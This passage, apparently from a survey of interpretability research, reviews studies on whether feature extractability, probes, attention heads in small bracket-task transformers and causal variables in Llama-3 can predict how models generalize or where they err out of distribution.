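| RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.81 | −0.26 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.78 | −0.56 | 0.55 |
| T5 | 0.57 | 0.73 | −0.91 | 0.04 |
| GloVe network | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

Comparing the two features generally worked better than measuring just one, but for T5 the core feature's description length was the best predictor. With at most 20 pairs per model, a correlation of 0.57 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.8. The GloVe network could learn only 11 of the 20 tasks and usually needed 50% counterexamples, so there was little variation to predict.

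The most impressive results come from training sets with no counterexamples, where the spurious feature predicted every label as well as the core feature did. Models still tended to follow the core feature when it was easier to extract, which no one could have predicted from the training data alone.

The rest of the correlation is less surprising because of how the researchers measured extractability. They let the whole pretrained model adjust its weights instead of training a small probe on frozen activations. Sentences with only the core feature were hard to generate, so for that feature the model had to distinguish sentences with both features from sentences with only the spurious one. This measures how quickly the model learns the core feature from counterexamples. The researchers then used this measure to predict how well the model does when fine-tuned with various numbers of counterexamples,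 so they were predicting one learning curve from another.

A developer needs counterexamples to make the forecast, and could use them to train or test the model instead. Measuring how easily a feature can be read out is therefore most useful for choosing between pretrained models, or for estimating how many more counterexamples to collect.

### Fine-tuning with rewards

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested the same idea on GPT-2 in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward instead of to match given answers. The model continued movie reviews, and a second model scored how positive the text was. The reward was high for positive text when the prompt contained the core feature, and for negative text when it did not. In one task, each prompt began with a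 rating out of 10. The core feature was a rating above 6, and the spurious feature was the word "review" in front of the rating.

With no counterexamples in training, the models earned more reward on prompts that separated the two features when the core feature was relatively easy to extract. When it was harder to extract, the model needed more counterexamples before it reliably earned a high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature. One task required 1% counterexamples, the rating task 5%, and a task that involved counting spaces 50%. In the rating task, the reward was correct on every training prompt, but without enough counterexamples the model learned to respond to the spurious feature, much as in goal misgeneralization.

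For most tasks, adding counterexamples did not teach the model to handle prompts with only the core feature, which never appeared in the training data. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a separate response to each kind of training prompt, which would look like using the core feature until a new combination of features appeared. In the space-counting task, a high share of counterexamples also made the model do much worse on prompts with both features, possibly because it had learned to always write negative text.

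The researchers excluded runs that failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature, so the results apply only to runs where training otherwise worked. They found similar results with a larger version of GPT-2, but that model is also very small by current standards. Marty and colleagues ran a more recent test in 2026, but they used semi-synthetic data.

### Birds on misleading backgrounds

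How easily a feature can be extracted before fine-tuning may help predict whether a model will use it, but finding the feature in the trained network is much weaker evidence. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, demonstrated this with Waterbirds, a dataset for classifying land and water birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The background matches the bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, so it is a strong but spurious cue.

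They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on versions of the data that differed in the share of images whose background matched the bird. The table gives worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. On gray backgrounds, the groups differ only in the type of bird.

| Training images | Test images with backgrounds | Test images on plain gray |
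|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on plain gray only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any birds on the wrong background and usually failed on the worst group, but it recognized birds almost as well as any of the others when the background was removed. The network in the last row was trained only on gray backgrounds, so it could not have learned to associate water with water birds, yet it too scored only about 75% when the backgrounds were restored. Some of the errors in the second row may therefore come from distracting backgrounds rather than from the shortcut.

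Kirichenko and colleagues recovered the core feature without changing the test images by retraining only the last layer, which turns the network's activations into an answer. They froze the other layers and fitted a new linear classifier to the activations for held-out images, with equal numbers from each group. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) report in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* that this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.8% to 91.1%. Group DRO, a training method that minimizes the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss, reached 90.6% before retraining the last layer and 90.0% afterward. Group DRO's advantage over ordinary training therefore came mostly from weighting the features better.

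A new last layer can make this much difference because, as Kirichenko and colleagues found, the network's output for an image is close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. If a water bird contributes 2 toward "water bird" and a land background contributes 3 toward "land bird", the network gives the wrong answer even though it has detected the bird correctly. Retraining the last layer can shrink the 3 without improving the detection of the bird.

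The network may have learned to recognize the birds before it was trained on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new last layer on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was already 88.2%, and training the rest of the network on Waterbirds raised this to 92.9%. On the other image datasets they tested, training on the task itself improved the features more consistently.

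Core features can sometimes be read out without pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on images that joined a digit to a photograph of a vehicle, as in Shah and colleagues' work on simplicity bias. When the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, a linear classifier could identify the vehicle from the activations almost as accurately as a network trained on the vehicles alone. When the digit always matched the label, the classifier could not identify the vehicle with high accuracy, but it could still identify simpler core features, such as a second pair of digits.

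In-distribution accuracy can also predict how readable a feature is without predicting whether the network uses it. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on Waterbirds and found that worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining rose nearly linearly with in-distribution accuracy. Before retraining, many of the networks had worst-group accuracy of about 20%, with little relation to their in-distribution accuracy. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and the spurious feature is gender, training without weight decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest after it.

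Retraining the last layer may not remove every shortcut. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applied it to images of skin lesions, where a patch was a cue for a benign lesion. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without one dropped significantly. The paper questions whether a better worst-group score means the network has stopped using all the unwanted features.

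### Less biased answers, more readable bias

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found that training a model not to rely on a bias made the bias easier to read out, so a readable feature is not necessarily one the model uses. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI with several methods that reduce the influence of examples a weaker model can answer using the bias. One method multiplies an example's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the weaker model assigns to the correct answer. With γ = 2, an example that the weaker model gets right with 90% confidence gets 1% of its usual weight.

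They then measured how easily a linear probe could detect word overlap by dividing the number of bits needed to send the labels without a model by their description length with the probe. A higher ratio means the overlap is easier to extract. The ratio was 1.9 for the pretrained BERT, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.9 after one of the debiasing methods. On the HANS examples where overlap suggests the wrong answer, the debiased model scored 74.0%, compared with 38.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. The score for ordinary fine-tuning varied a lot between the five training runs, but the other debiasing methods also made overlap easier to extract while improving performance on HANS.

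One possible explanation is that a model has to detect overlap to discount it. Anyone who ranked these models by how easily the bias could be read out would have expected the most robust ones to be the least robust. This doesn't contradict Lovering and colleagues, who measured extractability before fine-tuning and compared it between two features. But the same measurement can have the opposite implication when it is made after fine-tuning.

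### What a probe measures

Researchers disagree about what a probe's success means. A network's activations cannot contain more information about a property than the input does, so a sufficiently powerful probe could in principle do just as well on the raw input. The amount of information therefore can't be what makes a representation useful. Voita and Titov focus instead on the effort needed to extract the information, which depends on how the network has arranged it.

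*Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) also objects to standard probing because it can lead to paradoxical results. It proposes scoring each pair of representation and probe by its Bayesian evidence, which is the probability it assigns to the labels, averaged over the probe weights that were plausible before the labels were seen. This is closely related to description length. The probability of all the labels is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum of code lengths, as in the online code with one label per block. Both scores reward representations from which a probe can learn a property quickly.

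Neither score measures whether the network uses the property. In erasure experiments on BERT, Elazar and colleagues found essentially no relation between probe accuracy and use. Their result is compatible with Lovering and colleagues' correlations, because erasure tests what a model uses for its current task, while Lovering and colleagues predict what it will learn to use for a new one.

To show that extractability causes a model to use a feature, researchers would have to change how extractable the feature is and test whether the fine-tuned model then uses a different feature. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do this, and suggest first training the model on an intermediate task, such as parsing, that might make the core feature easier to extract. The complementary experiment would be to erase the spurious feature before fine-tuning. Cruz and colleagues suggest erasure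 as a way to reduce reliance on unwanted features.

### From a probe to a forecast

Probe results can predict some outcomes of fine-tuning without showing which feature the model will use. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz, 2022) predicted the accuracy of 25 language models on six tasks, using three probe results per task. The prediction errors were about 40% to 80% smaller than with random numbers in place of the probe results. However, 20 of the 25 models were copies deliberately damaged by training on scrambled text, so the probes may partly have measured the damage. The three results were also chosen from 84 (seven properties at each of twelve layers), which allows more than 95,000 combinations, and some will fit 25 models well by chance. Even a perfect forecast of accuracy would not show whether a model gets that accuracy from grammar or from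 word overlap.

Forecasting which feature a model will use requires probing both the core feature and the competing feature, and counting the training examples that separate them. If the model has already been fine-tuned, the forecast also requires evidence from the last layer's weights or from an intervention of how much each feature affects the output.

Without that evidence, Lovering and colleagues' method would give the same forecast for all 100 of McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies, because they all had the same ratio and counterexamples. It might correctly predict that most would lean toward word overlap, but identifying the exceptions would require looking for differences that arose during fine-tuning.

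## Small transformers whose attention patterns reveal the rule they learned

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025, since revised), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers from scratch on a task that two rules solve equally well. They then used each network's attention patterns on familiar inputs to try to predict which rule it would follow on unfamiliar ones. Transformers are the architecture behind BERT and current language models, but the ones in this study had only one to three layers.

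Each input is a string of up to 40 round brackets, and the network answers true or false. Under the counting rule, the answer is true if the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to pair with an earlier opening bracket. Depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets so far. The counting rule requires the depth to end at 0, and the nesting rule also requires that it never fall below 0.

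The rules disagree on the string "())(":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The counting rule gives true because there are two opening and two closing brackets, but the nesting rule gives false because the third bracket has no opening partner.

Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a network could get a perfect score with either rule. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. Every string in the OOD test set had equal counts but faulty nesting, like "())(". The training data didn't favor the nesting rule, but the researchers scored OOD accuracy against it, so a network that always counts gets 0% and one that always checks the nesting gets 100%.

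### Counting, nesting and the first bracket

The networks formed three clusters when grouped by their answers to the OOD strings. One followed the counting rule. Another followed the nesting rule approximately, typically with about 90% accuracy. The third, with 12 networks, answered true if the string began with an opening bracket and false otherwise. This scores about 55%, because about 55% of the OOD strings begin with a closing bracket.

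None of the 12 networks could have been using the first-bracket rule on ID strings, where it would be right only about 75% of the time. The rule accepts every valid string, but also the half of the invalid ones that start with an opening bracket. The networks must have had another way of answering ID strings, which the first-bracket rule overrode on OOD strings. A forecaster who worked out how the networks answered ID strings and assumed they would answer OOD strings the same way would have been wrong.

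Most one-layer networks seem to have gone through a first-bracket phase early in training. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues call what remains of it a vestigial circuit, a part the network used early on but no longer needs for its training performance. Weight decay seems to remove this circuit, since the 12 networks that kept it all had one layer and no weight decay. The evidence for the early phase is less direct, because the researchers saved each network at only five points in training and otherwise inferred the rule from an OOD accuracy near 55%.

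The number of layers made a large difference:

| Layers | Networks | Counted on every OOD string | At least 90% accurate by the nesting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

A likely reason is that checking the nesting takes two steps. If each opening bracket counts as +1 and each closing bracket as −1, a single layer can average these values up to any position, and the average has the same sign as the depth there. In "())(" the running averages are 1, 0, −1/3 and 0. Counting requires only the last average, but checking the nesting requires a second layer to detect whether any earlier average was negative. This doesn't explain why some three-layer networks counted anyway.

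With weight decay, one-layer networks always learned to count, and two-layer networks learned nesting more reliably. The number of attention heads per layer had no significant effect. Changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the training data, could shift OOD accuracy by more than 90 points, so the training recipe often didn't determine which rule a network learned, as with the 100 BERT copies. Architecture narrowed the outcome more. LSTMs, older networks that read a string one symbol at a time, all scored above 60% on the OOD strings, so none of them had learned to count.

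### Heads that track depth

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. At each position in the input, a head assigns weights to the positions it can draw on, and takes more information from those with larger weights. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues examined the weights at the end-of-string marker. They called a head hierarchical if these weights consistently depended on whether a bracket's depth was negative, in at least 80% of the strings that contained both negative and non-negative depths. There are two types:

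- A negative-depth head favors brackets at negative depth, which are the ones that violate the nesting rule. The revised paper calls it a violation-detecting head.
- A sign-matching head favors brackets whose depth has the same sign as the final depth. If the string ends below 0, it favors negative depths, and otherwise it favors non-negative ones.

On "())", which ends at depth −1, both types of head attend more to the third bracket. On "())(", which ends at depth 0, a negative-depth head still attends more to the third bracket, but a sign-matching head attends more to the other three.

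The researchers could look for these heads using ID strings alone, because many invalid training strings dip below 0. Among both the two-layer and three-layer networks, those with a hierarchical head had higher OOD accuracy. Networks with such a head almost always followed the nesting rule, but some networks without one did too.

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), an earlier study of transformers trained to generate balanced brackets, helps to explain the misses. The attention patterns of typical trained networks did not reflect the textbook algorithm, which keeps a stack of unclosed brackets, but the paper shows that networks with other patterns can also do the task. Even nearly equal weights on all positions can be enough, as in the averaging scheme above, and such a network has no distinctive head to detect.

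### Forecasts for networks held out of the analysis

The revised paper tests how well attention predicts the rule in networks not used to fit the predictor. The researchers randomly split the 270 networks into 150 for fitting and 120 for testing, and repeated this 50 times. They compared three predictors. The first was whether the network had a hierarchical head. The second was a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) given 15 general statistics about the attention weights, such as the largest weight and where along the string the weights were centered. The third used only the hyperparameters (number of layers, width and weight decay). The scores are AUCs for ranking nesting networks above the others.

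| Predictor | Random split | Unseen hyperparameter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hyperparameters alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

On random splits, the hyperparameters gave the best forecast, so there was no need to look inside the networks. For example, knowing that a network has one layer is enough to rule out nesting.

For the second test, the researchers held out all 30 networks with a given number of layers and weight decay. Only six of the nine settings contained both nesting and non-nesting networks, so they scored those six. Predictions from the hyperparameters fell to chance, but this was almost guaranteed, since width is the only hyperparameter that varies within a setting and it has little effect on the rule. Predictions from attention still scored well above chance, so attention held information about how a particular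 training run had turned out that the hyperparameters could not provide.

The same pattern holds within individual settings. In every two- or three-layer setting where OOD accuracy varied widely, the median accuracy of networks without a hierarchical head was no higher than the lower quartile for networks with one.

These forecasts require prior information. The random forest had to be fitted to the OOD results of 150 similar networks. The head rule needs no fitting, but using it requires knowing that depth distinguishes the rival rules. Anyone who knows this can also test the network directly on a string such as "())(".

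### Networks that turn statements into questions

The revised paper repeats the analysis on a language task, using the training procedure from *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024). A network reads a statement followed by a marker that requests a question, then writes the question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. Under the hierarchical rule, the network moves the main clause's auxiliary, and under the linear rule, it moves the first auxiliary in the statement.

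In the statements that the model learns to turn into questions during training, the main auxiliary always comes first, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait." The two rules produce different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The hierarchical rule moves the main auxiliary and gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

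Li, Kaufmann and colleagues analyzed 79 six-layer networks of about 19 million parameters each, which differed essentially only in their random seeds and all had perfect ID accuracy. They searched the first three layers for a head that put more than 0.2 of its attention from the question marker on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of ID sentences, and found one in 59 networks. The head's presence predicted the hierarchical rule with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for general attention statistics. Most networks that followed the hierarchical rule had the head, but its presence was a less reliable sign of the rule than in the bracket task.

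The researchers call this a main-auxiliary-detecting head, but ID sentences can't establish that. The main auxiliary in those sentences is also the first one, so a head that finds the first auxiliary would look the same. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with a hypothetical translation model. If every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor, a neuron that responds to male doctors could represent either the profession or the gender, and only new data can show which. A network following the linear rule also has to find the first auxiliary, so it isn't obvious why the head predicts the hierarchical rule. The relationship is a statistical regularity among these 79 networks and doesn't yet have an explanation.

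### Removing a head that predicts nesting

To find out whether the bracket networks relied on the heads, the researchers made every head weight all earlier positions equally and left the rest of the network unchanged. Networks with negative-depth heads became worse at following the nesting rule, as expected if those heads find violations. Networks with sign-matching heads became better at it, even though either type of head predicts nesting about equally well. Ablating one head at a time had smaller effects in the same directions, and so did replacing each head's attention pattern with its average.

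Removing a sign-matching head could help because every OOD string ends at depth 0, so a head that keeps to its defining pattern gives more weight to the non-negative brackets and less to the violation. This doesn't explain why networks that follow the nesting rule have such heads. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues conjecture that they are a side effect of learning the rule, or that they malfunction under distribution shift. They doubt that the heads are vestigial, because weight decay made them more common.

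The ablation results also depend on which strings the researchers use to label the heads. The improvement appears when they label heads by behavior on OOD strings. When they label heads by behavior on ID strings, as a forecaster would have to, ablating either type tends to lower OOD accuracy. The presence of a head that works against nesting is therefore not quite the same sign as the one used for the forecasts.

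In the question task, ablating the main-auxiliary heads changed average OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point, and ID accuracy stayed perfect. These heads predicted the rule without measurably helping or hindering it. The researchers therefore present the sign-matching result as proof that what predicts a rule can differ from what causes it, not as a general pattern.

In the bracket networks, an ablation's effect on ID accuracy was also a poor predictor of its effect on OOD accuracy. Setting all the attention weights equal lowered ID accuracy by only 0.5% on average but often changed OOD accuracy substantially. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that a network may have backup circuits that compensate for the damage on ID strings but become unreliable on OOD strings. If so, an ablation that has no effect on ID data is only weak evidence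 that a mechanism is unimportant. The same caution applies to Elazar and colleagues' erasure experiments on BERT.

### Instrumentalism about interpretations

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues defend their approach by taking an instrumentalist view of the attention heads they study. Instrumentalists in the philosophy of science hold that theories are meant to predict observations and that a concept such as the quark may be only a convenient variable, whereas realists hold that such concepts refer to real things. The researchers claim to have found a trace from which one can infer the rule, not the mechanism that checks nesting. They compare this to twin studies in genetics, which are correlational but can be more informative than editing a single gene, since the edit may disrupt unrelated processes.

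An earlier workshop version, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), used the argument against a common view in interpretability research that only causal intervention can explain a model's behavior. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a head can be useful for forecasting which rule a network follows even if the head doesn't carry out that rule. Such a head doesn't explain why the network follows the rule.

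Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) stress this difference in *Position*, which shares an author, Naomi Saphra, with the bracket study. They argue that a science of AI should be able to predict a model's properties from its training, but that such prediction is necessary but not sufficient for understanding. Someone could fit a curve to past training runs and predict the next one without knowing what drives it, which they call an "opaque success".

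Someone deciding whether to deploy a network may be satisfied with a predictor of its behavior that works for unknown reasons, but they still need to know when it will stop working. If a feature predicts behavior because it causes that behavior, there is some reason to expect the prediction to hold in other networks. A feature that merely occurs alongside the behavior in one population of networks could stop predicting it when people change how they train them.

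Causal evidence is no guarantee either. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used chat-formatted text to identify a language model's feature for refusing requests, but the feature failed to generalize to ordinary web text. In the next case, however, the variables with a causal role were also the best predictors of a language model's errors.

### A different population of networks

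How well an attention head predicts the rule a network learned partly depends on how common each rule is. Suppose a head occurs in 90% of networks that learned the hierarchical rule and 40% of those that learned the linear rule. If half of all networks learned the hierarchical rule, about 69% of those with the head did. If only 5% of all networks learned it, the figure falls to about 11%.

Training data can produce a change of this size. Qin and colleagues also trained their networks to copy statements, and the rule the networks learned depended on whether those statements included center-embedded sentences, in which a clause interrupts the main one ("My unicorn who doesn't sing does move"). When none of the copying examples were center-embedded, the networks failed to learn the hierarchical rule on all 50 random seeds. When all of them were, the networks strongly favored it. ID accuracy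 was 100% in both cases. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues did not test whether their main-auxiliary head disappears from networks trained without center-embedded examples. If it doesn't, the head would be a false positive in almost every network that has it.

Qin and colleagues found that some runs swung between high and low OOD accuracy throughout training while ID accuracy stayed level, so a forecast from one checkpoint might not hold for a later one. The bracket networks also often settled on the nesting rule long after they had mastered the ID strings.

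In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared several internal properties of transformers with 2 to 10 layers, trained on question formation and a similar verb task. Networks of intermediate depth most often learned the hierarchical rule. The size of the weights and the sparsity of attention grew during training in all the networks, including those that failed to learn the rule, so neither identified the best depth. A measure of how closely a network's internal computation resembles a tree was highest at the depth that generalized best. It may have succeeded because tree structure is closely related to the hierarchical rule. But it picked out a depth and not an individual network, which is an easier task than the one the attention heads were used for.

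A much larger study suggests that signs which predict generalization well on average often fail in particular settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin et al., 2020) used thousands of image classifiers to test how well 24 measures predict which of two networks has the larger gap between training and test error. Some measures did well on average, but each one was wrong every time for at least one kind of change, such as a particular change in width or depth. The study covers in-distribution generalization, so it is only an analogy here.

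Dziugaite and colleagues also give an example of how an indicator can fail. In a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, a small weight vector goes with low test error because training produces small weights when the classes are far apart. But multiplying all the weights by 10 changes none of the classifier's answers, so the size of the weights predicts the error only if no one has rescaled them after training.

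By this standard, the bracket heads have passed a modest test. They still predicted the rule when the number of layers and the weight decay were new, but every network had the same task, training data and type of architecture. The question networks required a different head with a new definition, though the procedure carried over: training many networks, finding a pattern that separates them and checking it on others. This is practical with networks this small, but hardly anyone can train hundreds of copies of a frontier language model.

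Li, Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are synthetic and that a realistic version would take further work. Larger networks may vary less from seed to seed and depend less on any single head. They note that both kinds of variation occur at larger scale but are harder to study there. They also caution that their main ablation changed every head at once, so it cannot establish what any particular head does. Some hierarchical heads may simply tend to occur alongside others that matter more.

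## Predicting a language model's errors from the variables it computes

An attention head can predict which rule a network follows without carrying out that rule. Predictions might still be more reliable if they used the parts of the network that compute its answers. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict which answers from a single language model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would be wrong, rather than comparing different networks.

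### Two checks behind one answer

One of their tasks, PriceTag, is to determine whether an item's price is between a lower and an upper bound. A simple algorithm for this checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and answers yes if both are true. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the model if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to some part of the model's activations, and changing that part has the same effect on the model's answer as changing the variable has on the algorithm's answer.

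An interchange intervention tests this by activation patching from one prompt (the source) to another (the base):

| Prompt | Above the lower bound? | Below the upper bound? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: between 5 and 10, item costs 12 | Yes | No | No |
| Source: between 3 and 9, item costs 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Base, with the source's upper-bound check | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the copied part holds the result of the upper-bound check, the model should now answer yes, even though 12 is not between 5 and 10. If it held the item's price instead, the model would check whether 4 is between 5 and 10 and should still answer no.

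A variable rarely sits in a single neuron, so the researchers have to search for it. Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a small set of directions in the activations:

1. Choose a layer and a word position, and start with a few perpendicular directions, the rows of a matrix Q.
2. Draw a base prompt and a source prompt that the model answers correctly, and work out from the algorithm what the answer should be after the swap.
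3. Replace the base activation with r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source. This takes the source's values along the chosen directions and keeps the base's values along all others. With a base of (2, 5), a source of (7, 1) and the first axis as the only direction, the result is (7, 5).
4. Let the model finish its computation, and adjust Q to make the algorithm's answer more probable. The model's own weights stay fixed.
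5. After many such pairs (10,000 in this study), measure how often a swap produces the answer the algorithm requires. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

In Llama, the best place to find both checks was the whole-number part of the item's price, in layers 8 to 10 for the lower bound and layers 11 to 12 for the upper bound. The model also seemed to answer no as soon as the lower-bound check failed.

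### From a variable to a forecast

Huang and colleagues' main method, counterfactual simulation, assumes that a model which answers a kind of question consistently well has a systematic way of doing so. If the model departs from its usual computation on a new prompt, its answer is suspect. One of their other tasks, naming the country a city is in, is the easiest illustration:

1. Run the model on the new prompt, say about Lyon, and record its answer and the activations that hold the country variable.
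2. Take a prompt that the model is known to answer correctly, say about Osaka, and copy the country variable from the Lyon prompt into it.
3. Check whether the model now gives the answer it gave for Lyon.
4. Repeat with other verified prompts, and use the share of matches as the score.

If 18 out of 20 swaps match, the score is 0.9, and the method predicts that the original answer is probably right. For tasks with several variables, the method tests each in turn and takes the expected answer from the algorithm. Another version uses the probability of the first few words of the output, so it doesn't need to extract an answer from free text.

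The swaps test only whether the variable leads to the answer, so the method can miss errors that come from a wrong value in the variable. If the model had stored Belgium for Lyon and answered Belgium, the swaps would also produce Belgium, and the wrong answer would get a high score. The method should do better when the right value is present but something else in the prompt determines the answer.

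Value probing takes less computation because it needs no swaps once DAS has found the variable. A linear classifier, trained on verified prompts, predicts the variable's value from the activations. The forecast for a new prompt is the probability the classifier assigns to the most likely value. If it assigns 0.98 to one value, the model has probably computed the variable as usual. If it assigns 0.55 to one value and 0.45 to another, the activation is near the classifier's decision boundary and the model's answer is doubtful.

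Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, unlike ordinary correctness probes, which are trained to separate the activations for right answers from those for wrong ones.

### Five tasks and ten shifts

Each of the five tasks came with two changes to the prompt that left the task itself the same but lowered the model's accuracy:

- **PriceTag:** a different currency symbol, or typos.
- **Repeated names:** the model has to output the name that occurs only once in a sentence. The changes were Chinese names in place of American ones, or a reworded prompt.
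- **Cities:** a prompt template in Japanese, or worked examples that all came from one country.
- **MMLU:** multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The options had labels such as "Alfa" and "Bravo" instead of letters, or there was a fifth option that read "The correct answer is A" (when it was not).
- **Harry Potter:** the model has instructions to pretend that it doesn't know the books, and the user asks which book a passage is from. An answer counts as correct if it gives nothing away. The changes were longer passages or a reworded request.

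The table shows AUC-ROC, the same AUC as in the X-ray studies, for ranking correct answers above wrong ones under one shift from each task. The confidence column uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its own output, and shows the best result from four ways of calculating them.

| Shift | Model's confidence | Probe on the prompt's last word piece | Probe on the causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
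|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Cities, examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, misleading fifth option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation had the best score on 8 of the 10 shifts, and Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 13.84% over earlier methods. The gain was large on the name and price tasks, where the algorithm is well understood, and small on MMLU. On ordinary MMLU questions, the model's confidence scored higher than counterfactual simulation, at 0.810 against 0.785. Questions about abstract algebra and international law have little in common except the multiple-choice format, so the only variable available was the position of the chosen option.

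The method also requires knowing how to read the output. When it uses only the first words, its score for the new currency falls from 0.856 to 0.624, no better than confidence. Value probing is competitive on only some of the shifts.

The most convincing result comes from varying the size of the shift. In the city task, Huang and colleagues took the prompt's two worked examples from one country and asked about a city in another. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and confidence and counterfactual simulation predicted its errors nearly equally well (0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%. The score for confidence dropped to 0.739, while the score for counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931. A likely reason is that the model often had the right country in its activations but repeated the one from the examples, an error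 that swapping should expose.

Huang and colleagues tuned the methods only on in-distribution data, so the predictions were not fitted to the shifted data. But half of the answers in each test set were wrong. In ordinary use, where errors are much rarer, a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms.

### A forecast for one input at a time

The accuracy lines fitted to image classifiers predict how often a model will be right on a whole dataset. Counterfactual simulation picks out the individual answers that are likely to be wrong, so a developer could use it to send those answers to a person for checking.

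However, the method can only check inputs the developer already has, so it can't certify a model before release. The developer also has to run the model on each new prompt and then rerun the computation for every swap, so checking an answer takes several times as much compute as producing it.

The method also requires an algorithm that someone has already proposed and checked. Huang and colleagues took theirs from earlier interpretability research. They hope automated tools will reduce this dependence, and they use MMLU to argue that a partial algorithm is still somewhat useful. DAS also assumes that the variable lies along straight directions in the activations, which may not be true of every concept.

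### Do the best predictors have to be causes?

Counterfactual simulation uses both the algorithm and causal features, so its success doesn't show which of the two matters. A fairer test uses the same kind of probe on different activations. Averaged over the ten shifts, correctness probes scored about 0.78 on the causal variables and 0.68 on the background (everything outside those variables). Probes on the causal variables scored higher on seven shifts, clearly lower on one and about the same on the other two.

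The probe on the causal variable scored higher than a probe on the prompt's last word piece, a common place to put one, on all six shifts from the three tasks where the two positions differ. In MMLU and Harry Potter, the causal variable is at the last word piece. Before the shift, the two probes had tied on two of the three tasks, with scores of 0.955 on PriceTag and 0.895 on cities, so on those tasks one could not have predicted from in-distribution scores which probe would do better after the shift.

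In the bracket networks of Li and colleagues, the sign-matching heads predicted the nesting rule without appearing to support it. Huang and colleagues' conclusion that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behavior is therefore too strong as a general claim.

The experimental results don't conflict, because the two groups were predicting different things. Li and colleagues compared many networks, so anything that training tends to produce alongside a rule can indicate that a network has learned the rule, even if it doesn't contribute to the rule. Huang and colleagues studied one network with fixed weights and compared its behavior on many inputs. A particular computation goes as usual on some inputs and not on others, so it makes sense to examine the computation itself.

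Variables that affect the model's answer don't always predict its errors well either. Some activations in Llama's early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it makes a mistake later. A component's role can also change with the data. About a quarter of the sign-matching heads that Li and colleagues identified on ID strings consistently favored the violations on OOD strings.

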